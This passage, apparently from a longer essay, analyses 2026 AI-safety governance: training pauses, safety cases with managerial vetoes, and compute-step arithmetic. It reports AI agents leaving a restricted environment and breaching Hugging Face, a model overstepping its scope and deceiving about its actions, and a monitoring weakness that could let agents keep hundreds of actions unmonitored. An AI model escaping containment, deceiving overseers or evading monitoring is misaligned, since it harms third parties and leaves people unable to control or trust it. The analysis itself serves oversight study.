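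GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models in that pause. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model overstepped its scope and was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done. OpenAI pulled it, which is the clearest example in 2026 of a test between steps changing a release decision. OpenAI hoped to train further models from the same base, so it gave up only one version and kept most of the investment.

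### Restraint or delay

On a favourable reading, learning by steps worked. The incidents exposed weaknesses while OpenAI and Anthropic could still respond, and both companies accepted delays. Detection took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack, but only 15 minutes in September. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new detection system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September result is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI built the new system knowing what had happened in July.

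The unfavourable reading is that the warnings came late and slowed scaling only briefly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after deciding that the model might have critical cyber capability, and the next serious incident followed within three weeks. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists another model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same month.

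Outside reviewers also found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents as signs of a loss of control. Those are allegations, and a company also finds more incidents when it searches more carefully.

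The evidence supports the favourable reading for September and the unfavourable one for July. OpenAI became much better at noticing one kind of failure, but only after an agent attack on another company, which the earlier warning from its long-running model had not been enough to prevent. If the danger had allowed only one mistake, OpenAI would have had no chance to make this improvement.

### Whether a pause makes the next step larger

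A common objection to pausing is that chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so developers make a bigger jump when they resume. Nora Belrose raised it in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). How big the jump is depends on how long the pause lasts and whether developers catch up all at once.

Suppose effective compute would otherwise grow 15-fold a year, everything needed for that growth continues during the pause, and the developer then adds the missed growth to a normal fourfold step.

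| Length of pause | Next step |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4 times |
| 25 days | 4.8 times |
| 3 months | 7.9 times |
| 6 months | 15 times |
| 12 months | 60 times |

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, so even in this worst case they would have made the next step only 20% larger. The objection is much stronger for a year-long pause, but a developer can avoid the jump by keeping to fourfold steps after it resumes. It would cover a 16-fold increase in two steps, with a round of tests between them.

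OpenAI did something like this in August, when it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards before restarting its largest run. This probably made the next step safer than continuing without a pause would have, although the company set no public limit on how much larger the next run could be.

Cancelling a release, by contrast, makes the public's next step larger without necessarily enlarging the developer's own. Customers went from GPT-6 Astra straight to GPT-6.2 Astra, with no intermediate model to adapt to, but OpenAI had tested GPT-6.1 and could learn from it.

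### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development.

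OpenAI took up this idea on 28 September 2026, during its second pause, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes them harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

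IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, such as a research head, a safety head and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and that each could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade other models, so that one faulty step does not contaminate the next.

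The vetoes reverse the unilateralist's curse inside the company, since the most pessimistic reviewer decides. In the single-decision model, one reviewer approves a harmful run with V* = −1 about 16% of the time, while three independent reviewers all do so only 0.4% of the time. But at least one of the three would block a beneficial run with V* = +1 about 40% of the time. Colleagues who read the same safety case will not make independent errors, so both effects would be weaker in practice. A veto at OpenAI also would not stop another company from training a similar model.

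By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that these changes had slowed its releases. It also gave four outside organisations access to its systems. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and this examination could help check the work of the company's own reviewers.

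The capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed around the start of December would extend a similar requirement to the whole industry. InfoCom reports that the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor a model, because OpenAI finds this harder as models improve. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, but the figures it has published for its own models come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

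The proposal would bring back a step rule based on measured progress, and it would share some of the weaknesses of effective compute. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how a model behaves once it has tools and a goal. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on honesty and respect for its limits, yet OpenAI still considered its base model good enough to train again. The other evaluations would therefore have to detect that kind of failure.
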